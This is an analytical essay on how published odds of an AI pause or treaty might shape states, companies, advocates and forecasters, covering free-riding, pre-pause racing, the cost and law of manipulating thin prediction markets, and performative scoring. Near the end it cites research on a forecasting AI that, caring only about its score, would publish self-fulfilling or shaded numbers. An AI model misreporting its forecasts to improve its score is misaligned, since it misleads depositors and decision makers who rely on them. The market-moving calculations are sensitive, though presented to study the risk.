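Confidence that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 American election seems to have made some officials relax. Westwood and colleagues cite reports that the Obama administration responded mildly to Russian interference partly for this reason. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said that because he was certain she would win, he felt bound to tell Congress he was reopening the inquiry into her emails. But these officials also read polls and talked to colleagues who expected her to win, so the published probabilities may have added little.

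A legislator who shelves a bill because a treaty is coming may want to avoid writing the rules twice. This leaves his country without rules if the treaty fails, but it isn't free-riding. The free-riding argument comes from the economist Scott Barrett, who argued in the 1990s that environmental treaties have to be in each member's own interest because nobody can force a state to stay in one. A simple version of his model, with invented numbers, shows how a state's incentive to join depends on what it expects other states to do.

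Suppose ten identical states could each limit AI development. A state that does so loses 3.5 units but gives every state, including itself, 1 unit of safety. If all ten do it, each ends up 6.5 units better off (10 − 3.5), but a state that acts alone ends up 2.5 units worse off. Treaty members choose their policy together, so they limit AI only if there are at least four of them, since three would each lose 3.5 units and gain only 3 units of safety.

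| Other states in the treaty | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 6.5 |

A state should join if it expects exactly three others to join, because the treaty takes effect only with a fourth member. If it expects four or more others to join, it should stay out and benefit from their restraint. The treaty therefore stops at four members, although all ten states would be better off if they all joined. A published forecast could turn a willing state into a free rider by persuading it that the treaty already had enough members.

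A *minimum-participation clause* can reverse this. It delays a treaty until a set number of states have ratified it. If the clause requires all ten, a state that refuses gets nothing and a state that joins gets 6.5, so each has more reason to ratify the more confident it is that the other nine will. High odds therefore make ratification more likely. But if one state refuses, the other nine would still gain 5.5 each by dropping the clause and going ahead. A state that sees this coming can refuse and get 9, so the clause works only if the other states would really let the treaty fail.

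The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had a milder clause, which required 55 ratifications, including industrial countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States rejected the treaty in 2001, it couldn't take effect without Russia. It came into force in 2005, after Russia had ratified it. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals had a participation clause too, but Barrett gave much of the credit for its wide membership to its limits on trade with countries outside it, which made staying out more expensive as more countries joined.

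These are environmental treaties, where a state that stays out mostly saves money. A state that stays out of an AI treaty might also gain a lead over its rivals, so the temptation to stay out is stronger. But a treaty between only the United States and China needs both governments, so high odds would tend to encourage them. The more likely free riders are other countries that would be safer under the treaty without joining it, and might therefore delay their own rules on AI developers. If enough development then moved to those countries, the treaty would protect people less than its drafters intended. Restricting sales of AI chips to outsiders could have the same effect as the trade limits in the ozone treaty.

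### Companies that hurry

People who expect a rule sometimes do more of what it will forbid while they still can. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn named one case the *green paradox* in 2008. If the owner of an oil field expects strict climate policy to lower the price she will get for oil in twenty years, she pumps more of it now, so emissions rise before the policy begins.

Sinn's argument is a theory about prices, and it assumes that owners can speed up extraction cheaply. If faster pumping requires a new oil platform, the prospect of strict rules may put investors off building one, so less oil comes out. The same applies to an AI company. It can start a planned training run early if it already has the chips, but it's less likely to spend several years building a new data centre if it expects regulators to stop it using the building.

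In a 2003 paper, Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found direct evidence that American landowners hurried to cut trees before they could be restricted. The Endangered Species Act can stop landowners from cutting trees in which a protected bird lives, such as the red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in old pines. Lueck and Michael examined more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990, and found that owners whose land lay near more woodpeckers were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, apparently to remove the pines before a woodpecker could move in. The landowners weren't responding to a published probability, but each could judge the risk by how many woodpeckers lived nearby.

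An AI company would have to judge how likely a pause was before changing its plans. Suppose it plans to start a large training run in a year. Starting now would cost an extra $50 million, but if it waits and a compulsory pause comes first, it would lose $500 million. It should start early if it puts the chance of a pause above 10%. A rise in the odds from 5% to 15% could therefore change its plans, but a rise from 40% to 70% wouldn't, because the company would already have started. Starting early would help only if the company could finish the run before the pause.

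What a company hurries to do depends on the rule it expects. If the rule will ban large training runs but leave existing models alone, the company has an incentive to train early. It would gain little from stockpiling chips, because it couldn't use them for large training runs during the pause. If the rule will limit sales of new chips but not the use of existing ones, the company has an incentive to buy chips. A treaty could remove either incentive by basing its limits on a date before anyone expected the treaty. The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, set industrial countries' limits on ozone-depleting chemicals as a percentage of their 1986 use, so a country couldn't raise its limit by using more just before signing.

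A company that decides for itself when to pause has no reason to rush to get work done before it pauses. When Polymarket traders put the chance of an Anthropic pause at 40%, any rush would have had to come from Anthropic's rivals, who might have seen a chance to catch up or expected the government to stop them next.

Published odds can reach investors quickly, as happened by accident on the night of the 2018 American elections. Partial vote counts skewed FiveThirtyEight's live forecast, which briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House. Westwood and colleagues report that odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50%, and that yields on US government bonds jumped by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Financial experts argued that this was unlikely to be chance, because little else was happening and the only open market was in London, where it was one in the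 morning. Traders may have misread the same partial counts themselves, though. The forecast was also famous and about to resolve, while Kalshi's pause contract was not famous and had no nearby deadline.

We don't know whether any AI company or investor acted on published pause odds in 2026. A burst of spending wouldn't show that they did, because competition already gives AI companies reasons to train early and buy chips. An internal company memo that cited the odds as a reason to start a training run earlier would be much better evidence. So would a change of plan soon after a large move in the odds that no news could explain.

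### When high odds help

The same company might respond to high odds by preparing to comply. Suppose the treaty would require inspections, and the company could build the record-keeping for them now for $20 million or in a rush after the treaty is signed for $60 million. It should build now if it thinks the treaty is more than one-third likely. Once it has paid, it has less reason to lobby against the treaty, and may want one so that its rivals have to pay as well, in which case the high odds would have made the treaty more likely.

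Officials may respond in a similar way. A civil servant who asks for ten staff to plan the inspection of data centres will look foolish if everyone thinks the chance of a treaty is 5%. If they think it is 60%, she can say it would be irresponsible not to prepare, and her minister can support talks without seeming naive. This account of how ministries work is plausible, but the experiments on voters and protesters don't test it. The officials of 2016 responded in the opposite way, though the result they expected required no more work, whereas a treaty requires a great deal.

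High odds could also win over undecided people, as polls did with moderates in the bandwagon studies. If such effects were strong enough, publishing a high forecast would make it come true, as on the hypothetical S-shaped curve.

### What would decide between them

High published odds would probably make advocates relax, on balance, only if the odds were already above 50%. The readers would also have to be people who work alone or give money, since those with friends in the movement may enjoy being part of a bigger campaign. Their relaxing would lower the chance of a treaty only if the treaty needed the work they stopped doing, which is more likely before governments have agreed on the text than after. A survey of funders before and after a sharp rise in the odds could test whether they relax, by asking if they had moved any money.

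High odds would be most likely to make states wait if a treaty could take effect without them, protected them anyway and did not penalize them for staying out. High odds would more often speed them up if the treaty needed their ratification or cut outsiders off from chips. A forecasting question only about whether "a treaty" would exist by 2030 would cover both kinds of treaty.

Companies would race only if the pause were compulsory, they had enough warning to act, and whatever they finished beforehand were exempt. They would also have to learn something from the published odds that their own lobbyists hadn't told them, which is doubtful for a thin market. But racing might start at lower odds than complacency does. In the invented example, the company starts its training run once a pause is more than 10% likely, while the players in the voting game relaxed only as the odds rose past 50%.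 If the chance of a compulsory pause rose from 5% to 30%, campaigners might work harder while the company was already training the model they hoped to stop.

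## Could an advocacy group move a thin market, and would it gain by it?

If higher market odds made campaigners for an AI treaty work harder, a campaign group would have a reason to raise the odds itself. It could buy Yes contracts until the price rose, then send the new figure to journalists. Its opponents could buy No to push the price down. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) calls this kind of trade a *speculative attack*, because the trader wants to change the price and has no new information about the event, and calls it *manipulation* if it works.

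### What it costs to move a price

Kalshi and Polymarket use an *order book*, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose the best offer to buy Yes in a treaty market is 8 cents, and the offers to sell are 100 contracts at 12 cents, 200 at 15, 150 at 20 and 300 at 30. The midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell is 10%. A group that buys everything below 30 cents gets 450 contracts for $72. If it then offers to buy 100 more at 28 cents, the midpoint rises to 29%. If the true chance of a treaty is still 10%, the 450 contracts are worth $45 on average, so the group can expect to lose $27. It can expect to lose another $18 if somebody accepts its offer for the last 100.

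The 29% lasts only as long as the group's offer to buy. In a busy market, traders who thought 28 cents was far too high would sell to the group until it ran out of money, but in a thin one the offer might stand for days.

Some markets instead use an *automated market maker*, a formula that always sets a price, so traders never have to wait for someone to take the other side. The best-known is the economist Robin Hanson's *logarithmic market scoring rule*. If traders hold *Y* Yes contracts and *N* No contracts, the price of Yes is e^(*Y*/*b*) ÷ (e^(*Y*/*b*) + e^(*N*/*b*)). The operator chooses the liquidity parameter, *b*, and each purchase moves the price less when *b* is larger. Raising the price from *p*₀ to *p*₁ costs *b* × ln[(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁)], where ln is the natural logarithm.

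If *b* is $1,000, moving the price from 10% to 30% costs 1,000 × ln(0.9/0.7), or about $251. The buyer gets about 1,350 contracts, each paying $1 if there is a treaty. If the true chance is 10%, the contracts are worth $135 on average, so the expected loss is about $116. The table gives the same calculation for other moves.

| Move in the price | Contracts bought | Cost | Expected loss if the true chance is 10% |
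|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 811 Yes | $118 | $37 |
| 10% to 30% | 1,350 Yes | $251 | $116 |
| 10% to 50% | 2,197 Yes | $588 | $368 |
| 10% to 5% | 747 No | $693 | $21 |
| 10% to 1% | 2,398 No | $2,303 | $144 |

Pushing the odds down ties up more money than pushing them up, because "No" contracts are expensive, but on average most of that money comes back. An opponent of a treaty could halve the odds for an expected loss of $21.

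The formula rewards honesty in the same way as the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses, so a trader who cares only about money does best by moving the price to her own estimate. The group therefore pays the $116 to display a number it doesn't believe. If it thought the chance was 30%, it would make the same trade and expect to gain $154, so nobody could tell from the trade alone whether it believed the number.

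Manifold uses a different formula. Its market maker holds reserves of Yes and No shares, and the price of Yes is the No reserve divided by the total. When someone spends mana on Yes, the market maker adds one Yes share and one No share to the reserves for each mana, then gives the buyer enough Yes shares to return the product of the reserves to its old value. With 3,000 Yes shares and 333 No shares in reserve, the price is 10%, and raising it to 30% costs about 321 mana, or about $3 at the rate Manifold offered in early 2024.

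Kalshi's pause contract trades in an order book, so the cost of moving its price depends on the offers waiting there. Trading volume is only a rough guide to these, since one trader with a large standing offer at 11 cents could absorb a big purchase. But at the start of June 2026, ClearMarket showed only $4 of trading in a day and about $5,000 in total. Kalshi can question a trader whose position reaches $25,000, which was five times that total. A group could probably have moved the price a long way with a much smaller position.

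### Moving a median without money

On Metaculus the group would need people instead of money. Suppose a question had only eleven forecasters, like the one on TikTok and a US-China treaty, and they had answered 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 15%, for a median of 5%. If four members of a campaign group each entered 50%, the median would rise to 8%. With ten members it would be 15%, and with twelve, who would outnumber the original forecasters, it would be 50%.

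This ignores the extra weight that Metaculus gives to recent forecasts, which would help the newcomers if the original eleven had stopped updating theirs. The group's members would get bad scores if they were wrong, but on a question about 2040 those scores would arrive very late. The members might not need to lie, because people who campaign for a treaty may sincerely think it is more likely than other forecasters do, and a site can hardly ban them for that.

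A group could also try to persuade the existing forecasters by posting one-sided comments under the question. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) calls this "manipulation through buzz" and suggests it as a subject for future research, so we don't know how well it works.

### Do prices go back?

For a long time, most researchers thought that prices recovered quickly from manipulation. For *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market* (2006), Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran laboratory markets in which each trader knew only part of what determined an asset's value. They gave some traders an incentive to push the price up. Those traders bid higher, but the others allowed for this and sold more readily, so prices were as accurate as they were without manipulators.

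However, in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2013) found that well-funded traders whose only aim was manipulation could ruin a laboratory market and mislead people who relied on its prices. Experiments like these usually involve students trading on simple facts, such as the number of balls in an urn, so neither result is much evidence about a treaty market.

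Rhode and Strumpf studied real election betting in New York, where people bet openly from 1880 to 1944 and party officials often backed their own candidates. Bets in 1916 totaled $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Democrats complained that year that money was going to Wall Street to worsen Woodrow Wilson's odds, because farmers in upstate New York paid attention to the betting. Wilson won the election, though not New York State. Alleged attacks of this kind moved prices, but the prices returned close to their old levels within days.

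Modern election markets recovered even faster. On 15 October 2004, one trader on the betting site TradeSports sold enough contracts on George W. Bush's re-election to cut the price from 54 to 10 in three minutes, but the price recovered within the hour. During the 2000 election, Rhode and Strumpf ran an experiment in which they placed random bets in the Iowa Electronic Markets, making up about 2% of all trading there. Prices typically recovered in a few hours.

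A trader with enough money can hold a price for longer. In 2012, someone on the exchange Intrade bet heavily on Mitt Romney to beat Barack Obama, and lost almost $6.9 million. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) uses a record of every trade. On election night, this trader spent over $375,000 in 90 minutes on orders that stopped Obama's price from rising above about 70, while it climbed on another exchange, Betfair. When the trader withdrew at 9pm, Intrade's price quickly rose to match Betfair's.

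Rothschild and Sethi couldn't be sure of the trader's motive, but they thought an attempt to keep up donations, morale and turnout was more plausible than a sincere bet on Romney or a hedge. Someone who simply believed in Romney could have bought the contracts for less on Betfair, though Americans had difficulty using it. A hedge was unlikely because share prices that year didn't respond to the election as they had in 2004. Rothschild and Sethi thought manipulating a famous market cost less than one prime-time television advertisement, but they doubted that the trader achieved any wider aim, because anyone could see that Betfair's price was different.

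Large markets aren't always accurate either. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang (2025) studied prediction markets during the last five weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. They found that 93% of the markets on PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, even though PredictIt was much smaller and limited how much each trader could stake. Prices for the same event also differed between exchanges. Manipulation need not have caused these errors, but they suggest that heavy trading doesn't correct every price.

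Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment is the best guide to small markets. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they chose 817 markets on Manifold, many of them about AI, and randomly raised each one's price by five points, lowered it by five or left it alone. None of their bets cost more than 200 mana, or about $2. The gap between the raised and lowered markets started at 10 points and fell to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after 60 days. Among markets that hadn't resolved by then, it was 5.9 points.

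The price recovered by 33% in a week in markets with more traders than the median, and by 17% in the others. It recovered by 47% where Metaculus had the same question and by 23% where it didn't, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Traders who could see a Metaculus forecast seem to have been less willing to trust the altered price.

In a smaller follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by four points in 110 markets that used a currency users could exchange for dollars. This cost them an average of $15.72 per market. Prices may have recovered somewhat faster than in the first experiment, but the markets the researchers had raised stayed above the ones they had lowered on every day they recorded.

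These results are compatible with the older ones. Presidential elections have heavy trading, constant news and a fixed end date, and the TradeSports attacks moved prices far enough to be obvious. A five-point change in a Manifold market looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded questions that would resolve after 2025 because such distant markets are less typical of other platforms. They noted, however, that these markets may be easier to manipulate. Questions about an AI treaty by 2030 or 2040 are markets of this kind.

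Manipulation of pause odds would also be hard to detect because pause questions are worded differently on different sites. In 2012, Intrade and Betfair offered almost identical contracts, so a persistent gap between their prices looked suspicious. If Kalshi's pause contract rose to 30% while a Metaculus question stayed at 3%, an observer could reasonably attribute the gap to the different resolution criteria.

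### Why other traders may not correct the price

A manipulator loses money to better-informed traders, which should attract more of them. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models this in a market where the other traders are unsure what price the manipulator wants. If their guesses are right on average, they can allow for her aim, and she doesn't distort the price on average. The more uncertain they are about her aim, the more a well-informed trader can earn, so more people become informed, and prices can be more accurate than they would be without her.

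However, the reward for correcting the price also has to be large enough to justify the work. In the example with *b* = $1,000, a trader who knows that the true chance of a treaty is 10% can buy No contracts until the Yes price falls from 30% back to 10%. She pays about $1,099 for 1,350 contracts that are worth $1,215 on average, so she expects to make $116, the same amount the group expected to lose. If the question resolves in four years, her expected return is about 2.5% a year before fees, and she loses her whole stake if there is a treaty. This is too small a reward to justify spending a week studying US-China diplomacy.

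Traders also can't tell a manipulator from someone with inside knowledge. If an obscure contract on a pause jumps from 10% to 25%, a cautious trader may wonder whether somebody at OpenAI has heard something and decide not to trade. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, the price never recovered if traders treated the market price as their own best estimate. Even when the eleven simulated traders kept to their own beliefs, the price recovered by only about 40%, because they were cautious and had limited money.

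If the group pushed the price as high as 80%, even a trader who had never followed AI policy might see that it was wrong and sell. For this reason, Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that modest pushes last longest, although they tested only one size of push in each experiment.

### Would the group gain by it?

Moving the price is cheap, so the group's decision depends on what it would gain. The price has to reach people with influence for the group to gain anything. Getting a market price into the news is now easier because CNN has named Kalshi its official prediction-markets partner and Dow Jones planned to use Polymarket data in *The Wall Street Journal* (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*). 24/7 Wall St. published the 40% odds of an Anthropic pause without saying how much money was behind them.

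But prices also become news when they look wrong. The TradeSports attack of October 2004 cost about $20,000 and got into *The Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. Rhode and Strumpf say that the attack could count as a success for someone who wanted press coverage. However, much of the news was that a single trader had caused the price to fall, which someone trying to hurt Bush would not have wanted reported.

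The group would also need to know which way to push the price. A rise in the market's probability of a treaty from 10% to 30% might persuade a foundation that one was worth funding. It might also persuade an AI company to start a training run early, and the evidence from polls, protests and climate surveys doesn't show which effect would be larger. If the group has no idea whether a higher price helps or hurts, the expected benefit is zero, and pushing the price isn't worth even a small cost.

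Opponents of a pause would face the same problem. Low odds could make a pause look like a fringe idea, but high odds could alarm investors into opposing regulation. Lowering the odds would cost less than raising them, as the table shows, and would be harder to notice, because nobody would be surprised by a 5% chance of an international treaty. If both sides traded, their trades might cancel out and only the exchange would gain.

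The risk of exposure would probably cost the group far more than the trade itself. If it had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being caught, and would then lose a $500,000 grant, its expected loss from exposure would be $5,000, more than forty times the $116 it expects to lose on its contracts. Exposure would probably hurt an AI safety organisation more than most, since it relies on officials believing its claims about risk.

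Exposing the manipulation would also harm people who had no part in it. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), managers used market prices to choose policies. They made too little use of the information in prices when manipulators were in the market, and they chose worse policies even when they wrongly suspected manipulation. An official who had read that campaigners were rigging the odds of a pause might therefore ignore an accurate forecast of one.

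So a false accusation could be more useful than manipulation. A company that disliked a rise in the odds of a pause could say that activists had bought it, and in a thin market nobody could easily disprove this. Suspicion can also fall on honest traders. In October 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that $30 million in bets had raised Donald Trump's odds on Polymarket, and many people suspected a political motive. The French trader behind the bets later said that he had none and had bet on Trump because he expected him to win. Trump won, and the trader made a large profit.

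There is no documented case of anyone manipulating the odds on an AI pause or treaty. The closest is Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, which moved prices on many AI questions, mostly about how fast the technology would develop. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, since a few hundred dollars spent on Kalshi's pause contract would have looked like an ordinary bet.

### People who decide the outcome

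People with power over an event can profit by changing the event instead of the price. An executive at any of the four companies in Kalshi's pause contract could satisfy its text by stopping one small experiment and announcing that safety was the reason. She could also stop a large training run for safety reasons but blame a hardware fault, and the market might then never resolve Yes.

A thin market gives traders little incentive to cause a pause, because there is little money to win. In the order book described earlier, somebody who bought the 450 cheapest contracts and then caused a pause would make $378, which is too little for any company to delay a model. An employee who already knew a pause was coming might still want the money, which is why Kalshi bars the companies' staff from trading.

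Several people have been penalized or charged for trading on this kind of advantage. The *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026), by the American law firm K&L Gates, describes two cases that Kalshi closed in February 2026. Kalshi fined an editor for a YouTube channel $20,397.58, including his profits, for betting on how the channel's videos would perform. It also suspended a candidate for governor of California for five years and made him pay $2,246.36 for betting on his own candidacy. Federal prosecutors also charged a soldier with using classified plans for the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to make more than $400,000 on Polymarket.

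The candidate broke a Kalshi rule against trading on any event over which the trader has direct or indirect influence. That rule could also affect campaigners for a pause, because the head of a group that lobbies AI companies to stop training may have some indirect influence over whether they do. It is unclear whether Kalshi would read the rule so broadly, but if it did, she could break it even by betting honestly on her own campaign.

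The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates Kalshi, has begun acting against contracts that one person can decide. According to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order*, the agency ordered a halt in November 2026 to markets on which words Trump would use in public, and Kalshi complied. The order followed the discovery that a White House teleprompter operator had made more than $100,000 on bets tied to Trump's speeches. In August, Kalshi had removed similar markets on sport at the agency's request, although one person familiar with the matter said they had drawn $90 million of trading a month.

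In September the CFTC had explained its concern that these contracts depend on a person's conduct, which may be "neither independently generated nor externally verifiable". A pause at an AI company fits this description fairly well, because a few managers can order one and outsiders can't easily check whether a training run has stopped or why. But a company has far more reasons than a speaker does to avoid changing its plans for a bet, and the order didn't cover the pause contract.

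Treaties are much harder to fake because no single official can make the United States and China sign one. A president could still move the price for an afternoon by saying that talks were going well, and an adviser who knew about the statement in advance could profit even if the talks then failed.

### What the law forbids

US law bans manipulating the price of these contracts as well as trading on stolen information. Section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's Rule 180.1 prohibit manipulative and deceptive schemes, and the agency cited both when it discussed the two Kalshi cases. Section 6(c)(3) and Rule 180.2 prohibit both manipulating a price and attempting to, so a group could break the law even if the price immediately returned to its earlier level. Section 4c(a) bans *wash sales*, in which a trader in effect trades with herself to make a market look active.

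K&L Gates also cites researchers who warn that advocacy groups could use their positions to create a story about an expected outcome. In February 2026, the CFTC said it had full authority over illegal trading on the exchanges it regulates, which include Kalshi, so a group could not assume that a small market would protect it from enforcement.

Manipulation would be difficult to prove because the law depends largely on intent. Buying 1,350 contracts to get a headline could be illegal, while buying them in the belief that a treaty is 30% likely is ordinary speculation. An email stating that the purpose was a headline would be the obvious evidence. American courts have not settled when a trader's motive turns genuine trades, made with money at risk, into manipulation.

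The rules on event contracts that the CFTC proposed in 2026 might make little difference to AI questions. They would let the agency review whether a contract was against the public interest, taking the risk of manipulation into account. But the review would apply to contracts that involve terrorism, war, assassination, gaming, illegal activity or something similar, and a company's decision to stop training a model doesn't obviously belong on that list. Exchanges do have a separate duty not to list contracts that are easy to manipulate.

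The act covers futures, swaps and similar financial contracts, so it probably doesn't reach Manifold's play-money markets, which use a currency called mana, or a Metaculus question on which nobody stakes anything. Those sites have to rely on their own rules and moderators, and on users who notice something odd. It is less clear whether the act applies when play money has some value. During Rasooly and Rozzi's main experiment, Manifold users could turn mana into charitable donations. The follow-up used a currency that could be converted to dollars, which was much closer to real-money trading. Manifold announced the end of that currency in February 2025, on the day the researchers had planned to finish recording its prices.

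## Should forecasters treat governance questions differently?

A forecaster who doesn't want to manipulate anyone still has to decide how to handle readers who may act on her numbers. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the US and China will be party to an AI treaty by 2035, and she knows that campaigners, funders and perhaps a few officials will see what she publishes. She could publish only the 10%, as she would for next year's inflation rate. She could add the assumptions she made about how people will react. Or she could describe the obstacles to a treaty and leave out the number.

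### Publish it like any other forecast

One argument for simply publishing 10% is that it would probably make little difference. In the invented example of discouraged supporters, a 10% chance of a treaty fell only to 9.95%, and nobody can forecast treaties that precisely. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec 2022) reports that the prevailing opinion among philosophers of science in the 1970s was similar, that predictions affecting their own outcomes caused only minor or easily avoided problems. Kopec thinks this opinion was premature and rested on too narrow an understanding of the subject.

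The argument about trust doesn't depend on how much forecasts affect the outcome. If a forecaster publishes 20% instead of 10% to encourage campaigners and they find out, they will start halving her numbers and read her next honest 10% as 5%. She would also have to know which way to shade her forecasts, and the evidence doesn't show whether higher published odds would help or hurt a treaty.

If a forecaster published nothing, her readers could still find a number in a thinly traded prediction market or a headline that doesn't define its terms. The weak point in the case for publishing is its assumption that hardly anyone influential reads forecasts. That may be true of today's treaty questions, but many forecasters hope that governments will come to rely on their work, and if that happens, the effect of forecasts on outcomes will grow.

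### Publish it with the assumptions attached

The newsletter essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes a dilemma for climate scientists. If they predict disaster, governments may cut emissions and prevent it. If they allow for those cuts and predict something milder, governments may not worry enough to make them. The essay recommends publishing two forecasts, one that assumes no response and one that assumes a response. Both can be accurate, and the first still serves as a warning.

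The essay also suggests that some disagreements about AI risk come from unstated assumptions about how companies and governments will behave. Treaty forecasts could easily differ for the same reason. Two forecasters who put the chance of a treaty at 5% and 25% might agree about diplomacy and disagree only about whether campaigners will still have money in 2030.

A reader's comment on another essay about AI forecasts explains why the assumption matters to decision makers. If we found a large asteroid heading for Earth, we would probably try to divert it, and a forecast that allowed for this might put the chance of an impact near zero. Someone who concluded that nobody needed to divert the asteroid would be mistaken. A funder would make the same mistake if she read that a treaty was 70% likely and decided her grant wasn't needed, when the 70% already assumed she would make it.

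The drawback is that readers may never see the assumptions. When 24/7 Wall St. reported the odds of an Anthropic pause, it left out even the definition of a pause, so it would probably have left out a paragraph about campaign spending too.

### Leave out the number

The best-known argument against using probabilities in AI policy is about human extinction, not treaties. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, a reliable model or her own record, and argue that none of these is available for extinction by AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while specialist forecasters gave a median of 0.38%.

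Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials can use such numbers well. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a cycle in which experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears. If that happens to a treaty forecast, an official may learn no more from "10%" than from "unlikely, mainly because neither side trusts the other's inspectors". The forecaster could then leave out the number with little loss to the official, which would also prevent people from quoting it without the reasons.

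The argument against giving numerical probabilities is weaker for treaties than for extinction. Governments have negotiated many arms and environmental treaties, which gives forecasters some past cases to compare, and forecasts about treaties can eventually be checked. Verbal forecasts can also discourage people. A campaigner who reads that a treaty is "very unlikely" may give up as readily as if she had read 5%, and she may take the phrase to mean 1%.

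Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain clearly how they made each forecast and what evidence they used, but don't ask them to stop publishing. They most sharply criticize surveys that report only a combined number. Their view is close to that of people who would publish forecasts with the assumptions stated.

Platforms offer little guidance on whether to treat governance questions differently. The closest thing to a rule is in Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, which tells writers to avoid questions that reward harmful acts. It asks them to imagine stakes high enough for someone to interfere with the outcome, and to consider whether that interference would be illegal or inherently harmful. A treaty question would normally pass, because someone who wanted it to resolve Yes could legally lobby for a treaty.

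But the rule covers only people who change events to win. Neither the guidelines (as of November 2024) nor Metaculus's longer FAQ (as of October 2025) includes advice for forecasters about readers who change their plans because of a forecast.

### Why a good score doesn't settle it

A forecaster who aims only for the best score can still be rewarded for influencing the outcome as well as for learning its true chance. On the S-shaped response curve for an invented treaty, forecasts of about 2%, 20% and 70% would each, if published, produce a chance equal to the forecast. If the true chance is *p* and she publishes *f*, her expected Brier score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term measures her error, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is, which she normally can't control.

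A self-consistent forecast has zero error, so its expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.02 for 2%, 0.16 for 20% and 0.21 for 70%. All three forecasts would be correct, but lower scores are better, so a forecaster who cares only about her score should publish 2%, and the treaty would then almost certainly fail.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this pull towards the extremes is general. When there are three self-consistent forecasts, a proper scoring rule always favours the highest or the lowest over the middle one. The paper gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, where 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true if published. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% tie at 0.09, so an AI that cared only about its score would be indifferent between them, even though the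 choice matters to the bank's depositors.

King and Mertens (2023) treat accuracy as only one of the features that matter in judging a self-fulfilling prediction. A treaty forecaster who agrees still has to decide which other features matter. If she publishes 70% because she wants a treaty, she is campaigning, even if the forecast is accurate.

The score can also reward misreporting when only one self-consistent forecast exists, as on the rising curve. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, analysed a forecaster who knows an event's probability, *p*, and chooses a forecast, *f*, to publish. In his "drift" model, publication moves the true probability towards *f*, to α*f* + (1 − α)*p*, where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, raising the published forecast by one percentage point raises the true probability by 0.1 points.

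He also allowed for audits, in which she is more likely to be caught and fined the further her number is from *p*. He proved that, unless *p* is 50% (or the event is certain or impossible), no strictly proper scoring rule makes publishing *p* her best choice, however large the fine. This is because a very small lie has almost no chance of being caught, while its effect on her score is not quite so small.

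For the Brier score, Chan derived her best number exactly. Without a fine, it is *p* + α(2*p* − 1)/(2 − 4α), provided that α is below 0.5 and the result is between 0 and 1. If the result is negative, she publishes 0%. For a treaty with *p* = 10%, the formula gives the following:

| Movement in the true chance per published point | Her best number | True chance after she publishes it |
|---|---|---|
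| 0.02 points | 9.2% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 points | 5% | 9.5% |
| 0.2 points | 0% | 8% |

The top row supports publishing as usual. The forecaster would gain less than 0.0001 in expected score by publishing 9.2% instead of 10%, too little to tempt anyone. In the bottom row, she improves her expected score by calling a treaty impossible when its chance is 8%. A fine narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If α is 0.1 and the expected fine equals the squared difference between *f* and *p*, her best number rises from 5% to 7.8%.

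Chan's "reversion" model covers forecasts that provoke the opposite reaction. If a forecast is close to 0% or 100%, the true chance moves towards 50%, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. The chance becomes *w* × 0.5 + (1 − *w*)*p*, where *w* = 4(*f* − 0.5)². Suppose *p* is again 10%. If the forecaster publishes 10%, the true chance rises to about 36%, perhaps because alarmed supporters rally. The only forecast that would match the resulting chance is about 22%. She gets her best score by publishing about 30%, which makes the true chance about 16%.

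The same scoring rule can therefore lower her number in one model and raise it in the other, and she would need to know which model fits before she could correct for it. The reversion model also exposes a problem with Chan's standard of honesty. He counts publishing any number other than *p* as manipulation, but *p* is the chance before she publishes, and in this model publishing it gives readers a forecast that is wrong by 26 points. He acknowledges that what counts as manipulation needs more work.

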